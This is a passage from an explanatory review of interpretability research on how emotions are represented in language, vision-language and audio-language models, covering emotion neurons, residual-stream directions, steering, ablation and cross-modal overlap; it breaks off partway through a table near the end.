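If a neuron's activation is 2 and the product in brackets is 0.3, the neuron moves the stream 0.6 along the emotion direction. The researchers ranked the neurons in each layer by their average contribution. They couldn't use such a simple calculation for attention heads, the separate parts of an attention block that carry information between tokens, so they switched off one head at a time and measured how far the emotion score fell.

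Most of the ablation effect came from two to four neurons per layer, or 56 to 112 in the whole model. The effect of ablating heads was similarly concentrated in a handful per layer, and ablating random neurons or heads had hardly any effect. The researchers also removed the instruction to express an emotion and instead gave the top neurons the extra activation that the instruction normally produced. The emotion score rose steeply with the first few neurons and then levelled off.

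This evidence is partly circular, because the same direction determines both the ranking and the score. If a neuron contributes 0.6 to the anger direction, switching it off must lower the score in that layer by 0.6, before any effect on later layers. Random neurons contribute little on average, so their small effect is expected too. The more informative result is that so few neurons account for most of the effect, which the ranking did not guarantee.

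A test of the model's replies avoids the circularity. For each emotion, the researchers assembled a circuit of about 560 neurons and heads and activated it without any instruction. Another language model judged that 99.65 per cent of the replies had the intended tone. Adding the emotion direction to the residual stream succeeded in 91.22 per cent of cases overall but only 67.71 per cent for surprise, for which the circuit always succeeded. The neurons were quite specific, since the circuits for two emotions shared only 5.6 per cent of them on average. The circuits shared 45.4 per cent of their attention heads, so the same heads may carry several emotions. The test shows that a few hundred components are enough to produce an emotional tone, but the researchers didn't run it with a single neuron.

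Steering along a direction transferred only partly to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another company. It worked more than 92 per cent of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5 per cent of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model resist expressing negative emotions.

### Neurons and directions across datasets

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, compared how consistent neurons and directions are across different kinds of text. They used tweets, dialogues, descriptions of events people had experienced, and text that a language model had written to evoke particular emotions. They found roughly 100 to 200 emotion neurons per layer with each dataset, but different datasets had only about ten in common. Two random sets of 150 neurons from a layer of 14,336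 would share one or two, so the overlap is greater than chance but small.

The neurons also changed with the prompt, and a neuron that seemed specific to one emotion under one prompt could be associated with a different emotion under another. The sets of neurons for different datasets overlapped more when the prompt told the model to identify the emotion, and Maheswaran and Desarkar suspect that some of the common neurons respond to the instruction rather than to emotion. Anger, joy and sadness shared some neurons in the early layers.

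The directions were much more stable. Maheswaran and Desarkar took pairs of texts, one expressing the target emotion and one expressing another, and checked whether the first lay further along the direction. Guessing would be right half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, an anger direction from the dialogues was right for 89.2 per cent of dialogue pairs, and one from the language model's texts was right for 89.7 per cent. The direction from the language model's texts scored 95.6 per cent for fear, against 97.8 for the one from the dialogues, and 77 per cent for surprise, against 70.5. These figures come from the best layer for each emotion, which inflates the scores of both kinds of direction.

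The comparison is somewhat biased against neurons. A neuron that narrowly misses the cut-off drops out of the set, so two datasets could produce almost identical rankings and still share few selected neurons. It would be fairer to mask the neurons found with one dataset and test the model on another, as *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* did with adaptive masking. But Maheswaran and Desarkar also replaced the output of whole MLP or attention blocks with output from a text expressing a different emotion. This rarely changed the model's answer, even across five consecutive layers, while replacing the residual stream often did. If no short run of MLP blocks carries the emotion alone, a single neuron is unlikely to.

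The effect of the prompt may also explain why studies disagree about where emotion neurons are. Lee and colleagues found them mostly in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* reports little activity before the 25th layer. When Maheswaran and Desarkar gave Llama-3.1-8B tweets with no instruction, their probes' accuracy peaked at 57 per cent in the early layers and then fell slightly. When they asked the model to name the emotion, accuracy kept rising and reached 81 per cent in the later layers. The model's layers seem to retain more information about emotion when the answer depends on it.

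### Sentiment as a direction

The evidence for directions began with sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in the residual stream of small transformers, including GPT-2. They used sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible", with 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. Five methods produced similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. The direction was spread over many coordinates, as expected in a stream without preferred axes.

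To test whether the models used this direction, Tigges and colleagues ran a model on two texts with opposite sentiment and replaced only the sentiment component of one run with that of the other. On phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, this reversed the model's judgement in 53.5 per cent of cases when they used a direction trained to change the answer. A direction found by subtracting the negative average from the positive one reversed 17.4 per cent, and a random direction reversed 0.6 per cent. The direction found by subtraction therefore affects the model's judgement, but it misses much of what the model uses.

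Tigges and colleagues also removed the optimised direction from every layer and token of a larger model, Pythia-2.8B. On film reviews that the intact model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, which is 76 per cent of the way to chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. They didn't match the removals for size, so, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, some of this difference could come from how strongly each removal disturbs the stream.

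Much of the sentiment information lay at commas and full stops. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the loss from removing it everywhere. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the model collects a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation mark and reads it from there later. In another task, the model had to infer a character's mood from an earlier sentence about whether he liked parties. The full stop ending that sentence had 0.29 times as much effect as the words before it when the rest of the story followed immediately, and 1.15 times as much when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between. The 2017 unit also shifted at the ends of phrases, so both kinds of network seem to summarise sentiment there.

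The sentiment direction responds to context as well as to single words. In GPT-2's first layers, it marks "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" as negative, but by the tenth layer it marks the word as positive. Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or just the main axis of several more specific ones. They also note that a single scale from negative to positive is hard to distinguish from two separate directions, one for each. These models also have a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative, so adding and subtracting this direction and the sentiment direction converts one description into the other. The sentiment neuron therefore clearly differs from CLIP's emotion neurons in having a single scale where theirs are one-sided, but this difference may have no equivalent in the residual stream.

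### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues extended this approach from sentiment to 171 emotions in a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 stories. The researchers calculated the emotion vectors from the residual stream, starting at each story's 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then removed from the vectors enough patterns to account for half the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text. Most of their tests used vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

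In ordinary documents too, each vector was most active in passages that illustrated its emotion. Adding a vector to the stream made related words more likely, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for desperation. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and grouping the vectors into ten clusters put joy with excitement, sadness with grief, and anger with hostility.

The valence axis explained 26 per cent of the variation among the vectors, and the arousal axis explained 15 per cent. The other 59 per cent is unexplained, so an emotion's vector contains much more than its pleasantness and intensity. The arousal axis was less stable, since in some layers it was a mixture of the second and third axes.

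The strongest evidence that the model uses these vectors comes from a test of its preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

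They then added a vector to the stream while the model processed the descriptions of half the activities, leaving the rest unchanged as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over a rival half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time after the 212-point rise and 15 per cent after the 303-point fall.

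Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with each vector closely matched the original correlation between its activation and the model's choices (r = 0.85). This is more convincing than the two examples alone, because a general disturbance of the stream would not produce different effects in the predicted order. But the researchers added the vectors at the words describing an activity, so steering may have made the model represent the activity itself as more pleasant or hostile rather than changing its overall mood.

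### The word-embedding objection

A word embedding gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. "Joy" and "delight" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, even though an embedding doesn't process sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues expect these simpler models of word meaning to yield a similar layout, perhaps even from the emotion words alone. They therefore treat the valence and arousal axes mainly as a check that the language model's emotion vectors contain meaningful information about emotion.

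The objection is strong because the stories came from prompts that named an emotion. A story about grief is likely to contain words such as "funeral" and "tears". Averaging over 1,200 such stories could produce a grief vector that reflects little more than this vocabulary, and the layout alone cannot rule that out.

Other tests are harder to explain by vocabulary. In one, the user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The early layers showed no systematic difference, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply. Fixed word vectors would barely differ between the two prompts, and the rest of the message is cheerful.

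The later layers also handled negation. When a user said they didn't feel an emotion, that emotion's vector was active at the emotion word in the early layers but fell almost to zero in the later ones. So simple word associations may explain the layout of the vectors, but not how the model activates them in context. The layout is therefore better evidence about how emotion concepts relate in human writing than about anything distinctive to transformers.

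### The search for a lasting emotional state

The 2017 network had to keep sentiment in its cell state because that state and the unit outputs were its only record of earlier text. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens directly, so it has less need to keep a representation of an emotion active throughout a passage.

This fits what Sofroniew and colleagues found. The emotion vectors were active where an emotion was relevant to the current text or the words about to come, and did not continuously track the mood of a character or of the AI assistant. In one test, the text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each person again. At each second mention, the vector for that person's emotion was inactive in the early layers but became active in the later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

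The researchers looked for a lasting state by training the probe for hidden emotions, which did well on dialogues but not on ordinary documents. They concluded that if the model represents a character's lasting emotional state, it probably does so nonlinearly or in the information that attention stores for earlier tokens and could retrieve when the emotion became relevant. The result shows that an emotion vector is not a constant reading of the assistant's mood, though the model may still have a lasting state that the linear probe missed.

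### Tests on open models

Several studies have looked for the same layout in models with publicly available weights. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies Anthropic's design to a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant. It again uses 205,200 stories written by Claude. The models in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) wrote their own stories, nine for each of the 171 emotions. These designs can test whether the layout depends on assistant training or on one model's stories. But language models wrote all the stories on request, so the objection about vocabulary still applies.

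Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to classify Reddit comments that human raters had labelled by emotion. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two using the model's activations, and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. They turned these distances into a two-dimensional map and compared it with human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 emotion words.

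To test whether the maps matched by chance, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times. The match was significantly better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including Mistral's last 14. The emotions formed a V, with near-neutral emotions at the bottom, pleasant ones along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Some psychologists draw human emotions in the same shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense. Choi and Weber report similar results for the larger Llama-3-70B.

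Although people wrote the comments, the models' task may have influenced the map. Choi and Weber kept only the comments that a model classified correctly, about 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral. The activations may therefore partly reflect the emotion word the model was about to give, and the selection may have favoured comments whose vocabulary made the emotion obvious.

Valence and arousal were also only a small part of the structure. Choi and Weber estimated how many dimensions the distances occupied from the variation λ along each axis of the map:

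effective number of dimensions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

In Gemma, the 20 emotions occupied about 17 dimensions, out of a possible 19. The classifiers distinguished the average pair of emotions with over 90 per cent accuracy, so most pairs were almost equally far apart. Emotions in Gemma are therefore mainly separate categories. Valence and arousal form a weaker pattern among them, which a two-dimensional map exaggerates.

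### Whether one neuron does what the 2017 unit did

The 2017 unit could classify film reviews almost as accurately as the whole network, and fixing its value changed the tone of the text the network generated. None of the studies of emotion neurons reports either result for a single neuron in a transformer. The smallest effective groups contain two to four neurons in each layer, and Lee and colleagues' groups contain more than a thousand neurons per emotion.

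Such a neuron could still exist, because these researchers selected neurons in groups and did not measure how well the best one worked alone. They also studied six separate emotions, whereas a single scale from bad to good might be easier to find in one neuron. Tigges and colleagues studied sentiment but concentrated on attention heads, and they thought individual neurons deserved more investigation. To repeat the 2017 analysis directly, researchers would train an L1-penalised classifier on the activations of a transformer's MLP neurons as the model processes reviews. They would then test the neuron with the largest weight alone, and hold its activation fixed while the model generates text.

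Directions in the residual stream come close to passing both tests. The sentiment direction separates positive from negative words, removing it eliminates most of a model's ability to classify reviews, and adding it changes the tone of the text the model writes. The 2017 unit can be seen as a direction of the same kind that lay mostly along one axis, perhaps because an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately. But Donnelly and Roegiest recovered nearly all of that unit's sentiment information from the other units.

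## Does a model that reads, sees and hears use the same neurons for an emotion?

Many newer models accept pictures or sound as well as text, and they usually process everything in one language model. A separate network turns a picture into a list of vectors, one for each patch, and an adapter converts these to the same length as word vectors. The language model then processes patches and words together, so each of its MLP neurons has an activation for each patch and each word. If such a model uses the same neurons for anger in every kind of input, switching off those that respond to an angry face should also make it worse at recognising anger in a voice or a letter.

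Shared neurons would be weaker evidence of a common representation of emotion if the adapter simply translated pictures into words. A photograph of an angry man would then reach the language model as something equivalent to "angry man", and the model's ordinary text neurons would respond to it as they do to words. The sharing could also begin only just before the model writes "angry", when it no longer matters whether the model saw a face or heard a voice.

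### A text model that receives pictures

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, connected by a single linear layer to BEIT, an image network trained only on pictures. That layer was trained on captioned pictures while GPT-J stayed unchanged. The researchers compare this arrangement to a question William Molyneux put to the philosopher John Locke in 1688: would a blind person who gained sight recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch? A 2011 study of people who gained sight through surgery found that they could not do so immediately, but learned to within days.

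The researchers tested whether the linear layer already translated pictures into words by finding the five vocabulary items nearest to each converted patch. For one patch of a snowboarding photograph, these were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". On a CLIP-based measure of how well words match a picture, the nearest words scored 19.17, about the same as random vectors (19.22) and well below nouns from human captions (27.89). This rules out a word-for-word translation by the linear layer, although the converted patches could still hold meaning in a form that their nearest words do not reveal.

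The researchers then looked for neurons inside GPT-J that link the picture to the caption. They scored each MLP neuron by

score = neuron's value × change in the caption word's score if that value rose slightly

The caption word was the first noun that GPT-J generated. The researchers used the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream to find which words the neuron makes more likely. Neuron 2019 in layer 14 responded to horses in pictures and made "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of the model's 28 layers. For 12 kinds of object, the neurons were active over the part of the picture that showed the object more often than random neurons from the same layers.

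Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4 per cent of GPT-J's MLP neurons, lowered the probability of the caption word by 80 per cent on average and removed concepts from the captions. Switching off 6,400 random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that word. The stronger evidence for sharing is that GPT-J's weights were not changed to handle pictures. The horse neuron must have acquired its connections from text, and GPT-J then used the same connections when processing pictures. The experiments show which pictures activate a neuron and which words it promotes, but they do not show whether the horse neuron is active when GPT-J reads about horses.

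None of this concerned emotion. The caption nouns named objects and people, and the neurons listed by Schwettmann and colleagues promote words for animals, vehicles, food, sport and rivers. One neuron's list of words begins with "hysterical", but the next four are names.

### Features shared by drawings and descriptions

In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) of Anthropic tested Claude models on both reading and drawing, using the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. They gave the models faces drawn with typed characters and others written as SVG code, in which commands such as "circle" define the shapes. They removed any labels that named the parts. One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 was active on the eyes in both kinds of drawing and on prose about eyes in several languages. It responded to an "@" only when the preceding lines had begun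 to form a head, so it was not simply detecting the symbol.

The researchers found their steering features by looking at plain sentences. The closest to an emotion was a feature that is active where the next word is likely to be "smile". Steering a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against this feature also changed the shape of the mouths it drew. The model copied a smiling face as a frowning one, and at half the strength it drew a straight mouth.

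The feature concerned smiles rather than happiness, and the model received both drawings as text. The result shows one feature responding to very different kinds of writing, but no image network was involved. Tarng and colleagues present the work as preliminary and give examples rather than success rates. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that real pictures and text about the same concept activate some of the same features in multimodal models, but this evidence is also qualitative.

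### From an emotional picture to a description

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied emotion in real pictures. They worked mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 36 layers. They took pictures of people expressing emotions and used Google's image editor Nano Banana to make the expressions neutral while preserving the rest. Both pictures in each pair came with the same account of a neutral event, written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Any difference in the vision-language model's response should therefore come from the emotion in the picture, if the editor changed nothing else.

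The researchers used 250 pairs, each with an emotional and a neutral picture, to calculate a direction for each of four basic emotions. They subtracted the model's activations for the neutral picture from those for the emotional one at the last input token, then averaged the differences over pairs where the model's response had expressed the emotion. Adding these directions to the residual stream had the most effect in layers 16 to 22, peaking at layer 19. Adding the anger direction at layer 19 raised the share of responses that expressed anger by about 40 per cent in relative terms.

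To find the components responsible, they used activation patching. The researchers run the model on the emotional picture and record the activations of every component, such as an attention head. They then run it on the neutral picture, but replace one component's activation with the recorded one. If that component carries the emotion, the model should behave more as it did with the emotional picture. The measure is

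effect = (patched score − neutral score) / (emotional score − neutral score)

Suppose the score is 0.1 for the neutral picture, 0.5 for the angry one and 0.4 for the neutral picture with one head patched. The effect is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75, so patching this head restores three-quarters of the difference. The score usually measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another. Zhang and colleagues wanted free descriptions, which have no single correct word, so for heads they used the cosine similarity between an attention block's output and the emotion direction.

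Patching at different positions showed how information about the picture's emotion moved through the model. In layers 0 to 7, patching the picture's tokens had the largest effect, raising the rate of correct emotional descriptions by 15.0 per cent. In layers 8 to 18, patching the written prompt's tokens had the largest effect (16.2 per cent), and from layer 19 onwards, patching the last token did (17.3 per cent). So information about the picture's emotion collects at the prompt's tokens before the model starts to write.

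The attention heads that carried this information to layer 19 differed by emotion, although sadness, anger and fear shared some. The heads that mattered for the final layer were the same for all the emotions. Masking the heads for anger made the descriptions much less angry, and restoring them brought the anger back. Doing the same with random heads had almost no effect.

Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect on the important heads:

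estimated effect = (activation for emotional picture − activation for neutral picture) × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 2 for the angry picture and 0.5 for the neutral one, and the gradient is 0.1, its estimated effect is 0.15. The middle layers contained neurons for situations that might provoke an emotion, such as "killing" for anger, and later layers contained neurons for the emotion itself, such as "angry".

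This order suggests that the language model, not the adapter, turns the picture into emotion words, as in GPT-J. By layer 19, well before the final layer, the anger direction already corresponds to words such as "aggressive".

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the model by doubling the attention scores that selected heads gave to the picture and multiplying the activations of selected neurons by 1.5. The average score on nine emotion datasets rose from 58.1 to 64.8 per cent, and scores on tests of general ability changed little. Amplifying only the neurons raised the score on one dataset, MER2023, from 53.92 to 59.12 per cent, while amplifying the same number of random neurons gave 54.99. On all three datasets in this comparison, amplifying the selected neurons gave scores 4 to 5 percentage points higher than amplifying random ones.

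The gain shows that the selected neurons help the model describe emotions. But the researchers amplified the neurons for all the emotions together, so the gain does not show that each set affects only its own emotion. They also traced the neurons using emotional pictures and neutral text, so the experiment does not show whether the same neurons would respond to an angry letter.

### Four ways to find emotion neurons in speech

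The most detailed evidence for speech comes from *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which accept recorded speech and answer in text. They gave each model clips from three collections and asked it to choose the speaker's emotion from a list. For the clips a model labelled correctly, they measured each MLP neuron's firing rate, the share of tokens on which its activation was positive.

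They then ranked the neurons for each emotion in four ways. These invented neurons show how the rankings differ:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate for anger | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Firing rate for each of three other emotions | 0.88 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Score by firing rate (highest wins) | **0.90** | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Score by entropy (lowest wins) | 1.39 | **0** | 1.29 |
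| Score by difference from the average rate (highest wins) | 0.015 | 0.023 | **0.225** |
| Score by lead over the second-highest rate (highest wins) | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.30** |

Ranking by firing rate selects neuron A, which is active for everything. Ranking by entropy selects neuron B, which responds only to anger but rarely fires. The other two methods select neuron C, which fires often, and clearly more for anger than for other emotions.

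For each method, the researchers switched off the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for one emotion. They then measured the change in accuracy on clips of that emotion and, after the slash, the average change on clips of the other emotions. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the three collections:

| Method of selection | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
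| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Difference from average | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Lead over second | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Switching off the neurons with the highest firing rates either barely changed accuracy or changed it for every emotion, whereas the last two methods found neurons with a large effect on accuracy for one emotion and little effect on the rest.

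*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) explains why strong activity is a poor guide in vision-language models. A very active neuron may be polysemantic, suppress an answer, or write information that attention heads later filter out. The weak results for entropy also matter for text, because Lee and colleagues used entropy to find emotion neurons in Llama. Their uneven results may partly reflect their method rather than how the model represents emotions.

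Amplifying the neurons for the correct emotion raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. Amplifying the neurons for every emotion at once had effects ranging from a 4.2-point loss to a 2.1-point gain, depending on the model, the dataset and the strength of amplification. Zhang and colleagues gained much more from a similar mixture of neurons in Qwen3-VL, perhaps because they chose neurons by their estimated effect on important heads rather than by their firing rates, though the models and tasks also differed.

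In Qwen2.5-Omni, neurons selected for an emotion using one speech dataset still tended to affect that emotion most in another. Most of the effect carried over between some pairs of datasets, but much less did between others, and neurons for neutral speech transferred worst. The researchers suggest that the model may identify neutral speech by the absence of other emotions, in which case it would not need dedicated neurons for it.

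### Neurons shared by voices and faces

Members of the same group then compared hearing with seeing. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accept both sound and pictures. They selected one set of neurons per emotion from speech and another from photographs of faces, ranking neurons by their lead over the second-highest firing rate. The emotions were anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. The table shows accuracy, and the change in percentage points after switching off each set with the kind of input that had produced it:

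| Model | Faces, intact | Matched emotion | Other emotions | Voices, intact | Matched emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 60.5% | −25.8 | +2.5 | 35.9% | −14.9 | +1.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.0% | −10.3 | +0.8 | 27.5% | −5.3 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.6% | −10.4 | +0.3 | 36.9% | −11.7 | +1.7 |

Random sets of the same size changed accuracy by at most about one point. So each model has neurons that matter for particular facial expressions and neurons that matter for particular emotions in speech.

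To see whether these are the same neurons, the researchers divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. In a model with 400,000 neurons, each set would contain 2,000. Two random sets would share about 10, giving an overlap of 10 / 3,990, or 0.25 per cent. In all three models the overlap was small, but it was consistently larger when the emotions matched than when they differed. The neurons for angry voices, for example, overlap more with those for angry faces than with those for happy faces, but most of them are not among the neurons for angry faces.

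The researchers also switched off the neurons identified from speech while the model judged faces, and vice versa. In both directions, accuracy fell more for the matched emotion than for the others, and amplifying the neurons favoured the matched emotion. These effects were stronger and more specific than those of random neurons. This is the most direct evidence so far for shared emotion neurons in a multimodal model, but it concerns groups containing 0.5 per cent of a model's neurons, so it does not identify a single neuron for anger.

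The two kinds of input may also share more neurons than a small overlap suggests. MiniCPM-o correctly identified only 27.5 per cent of the emotions in speech, while guessing would score 20 per cent. If it guessed whenever it did not recognise the emotion, about two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky. The researchers selected speech neurons using clips the model answered correctly, so it may not have recognised the emotion in many of those clips.

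Even within speech, the neurons selected for an emotion depend on the recordings used. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, selected neurons separately for each language and found minimal overlap between the sets. Adding recordings did not help, since the results levelled off after about 50 examples. The full neuron rankings correlated weakly to moderately across languages, so the low overlap is partly due to the cut-off used to select neurons, as it was for Maheswaran and Desarkar's text neurons.

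To measure what the languages shared, they split each neuron's firing rate into four parts: its usual level, a shift for the language, a response to the emotion shared by all languages, and a response to the emotion specific to one language. Among the most selective neurons, the shared response accounted for between 30 per cent (Qwen2.5-Omni) and 59 per cent (MiniCPM-o) of the emotion-related variation. The rest could reflect differences between the recordings as well as the languages, because each language's recordings came from a different collection.

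The neurons for anger in English speech and in Mandarin speech can therefore overlap very little, even though both sets were found using audio. So a small overlap between voices and faces is not good evidence that a model processes hearing and vision separately. Comparing two collections of faces and two of voices would show how much of the difference comes from the modality.

### Recognising an emotion or choosing its name

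Another possible explanation for the transfer between voices and faces is that switching off the anger neurons only makes the model less likely to answer "anger", whatever it has seen or heard, as with Lee and colleagues' disgust neurons. The model would then mistake fewer other faces for angry ones, so its accuracy on those faces might rise slightly. The table shows this pattern, although genuine anger neurons could produce it too. Counting how often the model wrongly answers "anger" would help to distinguish a change in how readily it gives that answer from a loss of information about faces.

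Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options and had the model answer with a letter, so a neuron could not help it answer correctly just by favouring one letter or directly promoting the word "anger". They also excluded the instructions when measuring firing rates. But their intervention, as they define it, applies at every token, including those in the answer options. If the selected neurons help represent the meaning of the written word "anger", switching them off could make it harder for the model to choose that option for both voices and faces.

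That would still be a form of sharing, because neurons selected from faces would also matter for a written word, but it would not show that voices and faces activate a common representation before the model begins selecting an answer. Applying the intervention only at the picture or sound tokens would test this. If accuracy on the matched emotion still fell, the neurons would be carrying emotional information before the model compared it with the options.

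A model could identify the emotion in recorded speech from the words alone. For example, someone who shouts "I'm furious" expresses anger in both tone and words. Recording the same sentence in several tones would prevent this, because the words would be the same for each emotion.

None of these experiments selected emotion neurons using written text and then switched them off while the model judged faces or voices. The models in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* also accept text, so researchers could run this test with angry letters and the same ranking method. The letters would have to avoid naming the emotion, because otherwise the selected neurons might respond only to the word.

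## Do emotions read in text and seen in images have the same internal layout?

A model can arrange emotions the same way for words and pictures, for example with fear close to surprise and both far from happiness, even if the two activate mostly different neurons. Xing and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far, on three vision-language models with about eight billion parameters each (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3).

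The researchers used six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and seven sources of examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL each wrote 1,200 stories for every emotion. Photographs of real faces came from two collections, AffectNet and RAF-DB. An image generator produced a set of portraits and a set of scenes whose atmosphere suggests an emotion. With only one set of stories and one set of images, the researchers could not have told whether a difference was between text and images in general or only between those two sets.

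### From examples to vectors

For each model and source, the researchers averaged the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the model. They averaged over each story from its 50th token onward, or over all the patches of each image. They then followed much the same recipe as for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If μₑ is the average for emotion e, and μ̄ is the average over all six emotions, the emotion vector vₑ is

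dₑ = μₑ − μ̄

vₑ = (dₑ − nₑ) / length of (dₑ − nₑ)

Here nₑ is the part of dₑ that lies along the main patterns in emotionally neutral stories or images. Suppose that dₑ for anger is (3, 4, 5) and that neutral examples vary only in the third position. Then nₑ is (0, 0, 5), and subtracting it from dₑ leaves (3, 4, 0). Dividing by the length of this vector, which is 5, gives the anger vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Every emotion vector is scaled to a length of 1 in this way.

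The emotion word from the prompt, or its noun or adjective form, appeared in only 0.14 per cent of the inspected Qwen3-Max stories and 0.85 per cent of the Qwen3-VL stories. The text vectors are therefore unlikely to detect only the emotion's name, though they could still reflect related vocabulary.

The image vectors contain usable information about emotion. When the researchers gave each AffectNet photograph the label of the best-fitting vector from Qwen3-VL, 51.4 per cent of the labels were correct, compared with 47.6 per cent when they asked the model for the label directly.

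### Which emotions lie close together

Three models and seven sources give 21 sets of vectors. The main axis of each set generally followed human ratings of valence (median correlation 0.90), while the second axis followed ratings of arousal less closely (0.58). Each correlation is based on only six emotions, and the finer relations among the emotions are more informative.

To compare those relations, Xing and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of emotions. Six emotions make 15 pairs, and if two sets of vectors have the same layout, their 15 distances should fall in the same order. The rank correlation between the distances for AffectNet faces and those for Qwen3-Max stories was 0.60 to 0.66 in the three models, so the two layouts are similar but far from identical.

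The source of the examples affected the layout more than the model did. The median rank correlation was 0.95 between different models given the same source, but 0.66 between different sources in the same model. Much of this difference came from RAF-DB, whose median correlation with the other sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the rest.

In AffectNet, disgust lies near anger and fear near surprise, whereas in RAF-DB, disgust lies near happiness and fear near anger. Of the 50 RAF-DB photographs closest to Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, only 8 per cent were labelled "disgust", while 46 per cent were labelled "happiness". RAF-DB's smaller size probably does not explain the difference, because AffectNet's agreement with the stories hardly changed when the researchers cut it to 377 photographs per emotion. They suggest that the two collections emphasise different visual forms of the same emotions.

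A study that uses only one source can't detect such differences. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares emotion vectors across Google's Gemma 2 models, using the same stories by Claude for every model, so it doesn't show whether the correspondence between models would hold for stories by a different author.

Xing and colleagues also report linear CKA, which compares the whole set of relations at once and equals 1 for identical layouts. The median CKA between different sources was 0.90. This is only slightly higher than the CKA of about 0.86 that six equally spaced vectors, which have no distinctive layout, would have with Qwen3-VL's vectors from the Qwen3-Max stories.

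### Predicting the sixth emotion from the other five

The low cosines between text and image vectors for the same emotion (0.15 to 0.31) do not rule out a shared layout, because one layout can be a rotated copy of another, as in these invented vectors:

| Emotion | Set A | Set B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Anger | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
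| Sadness | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

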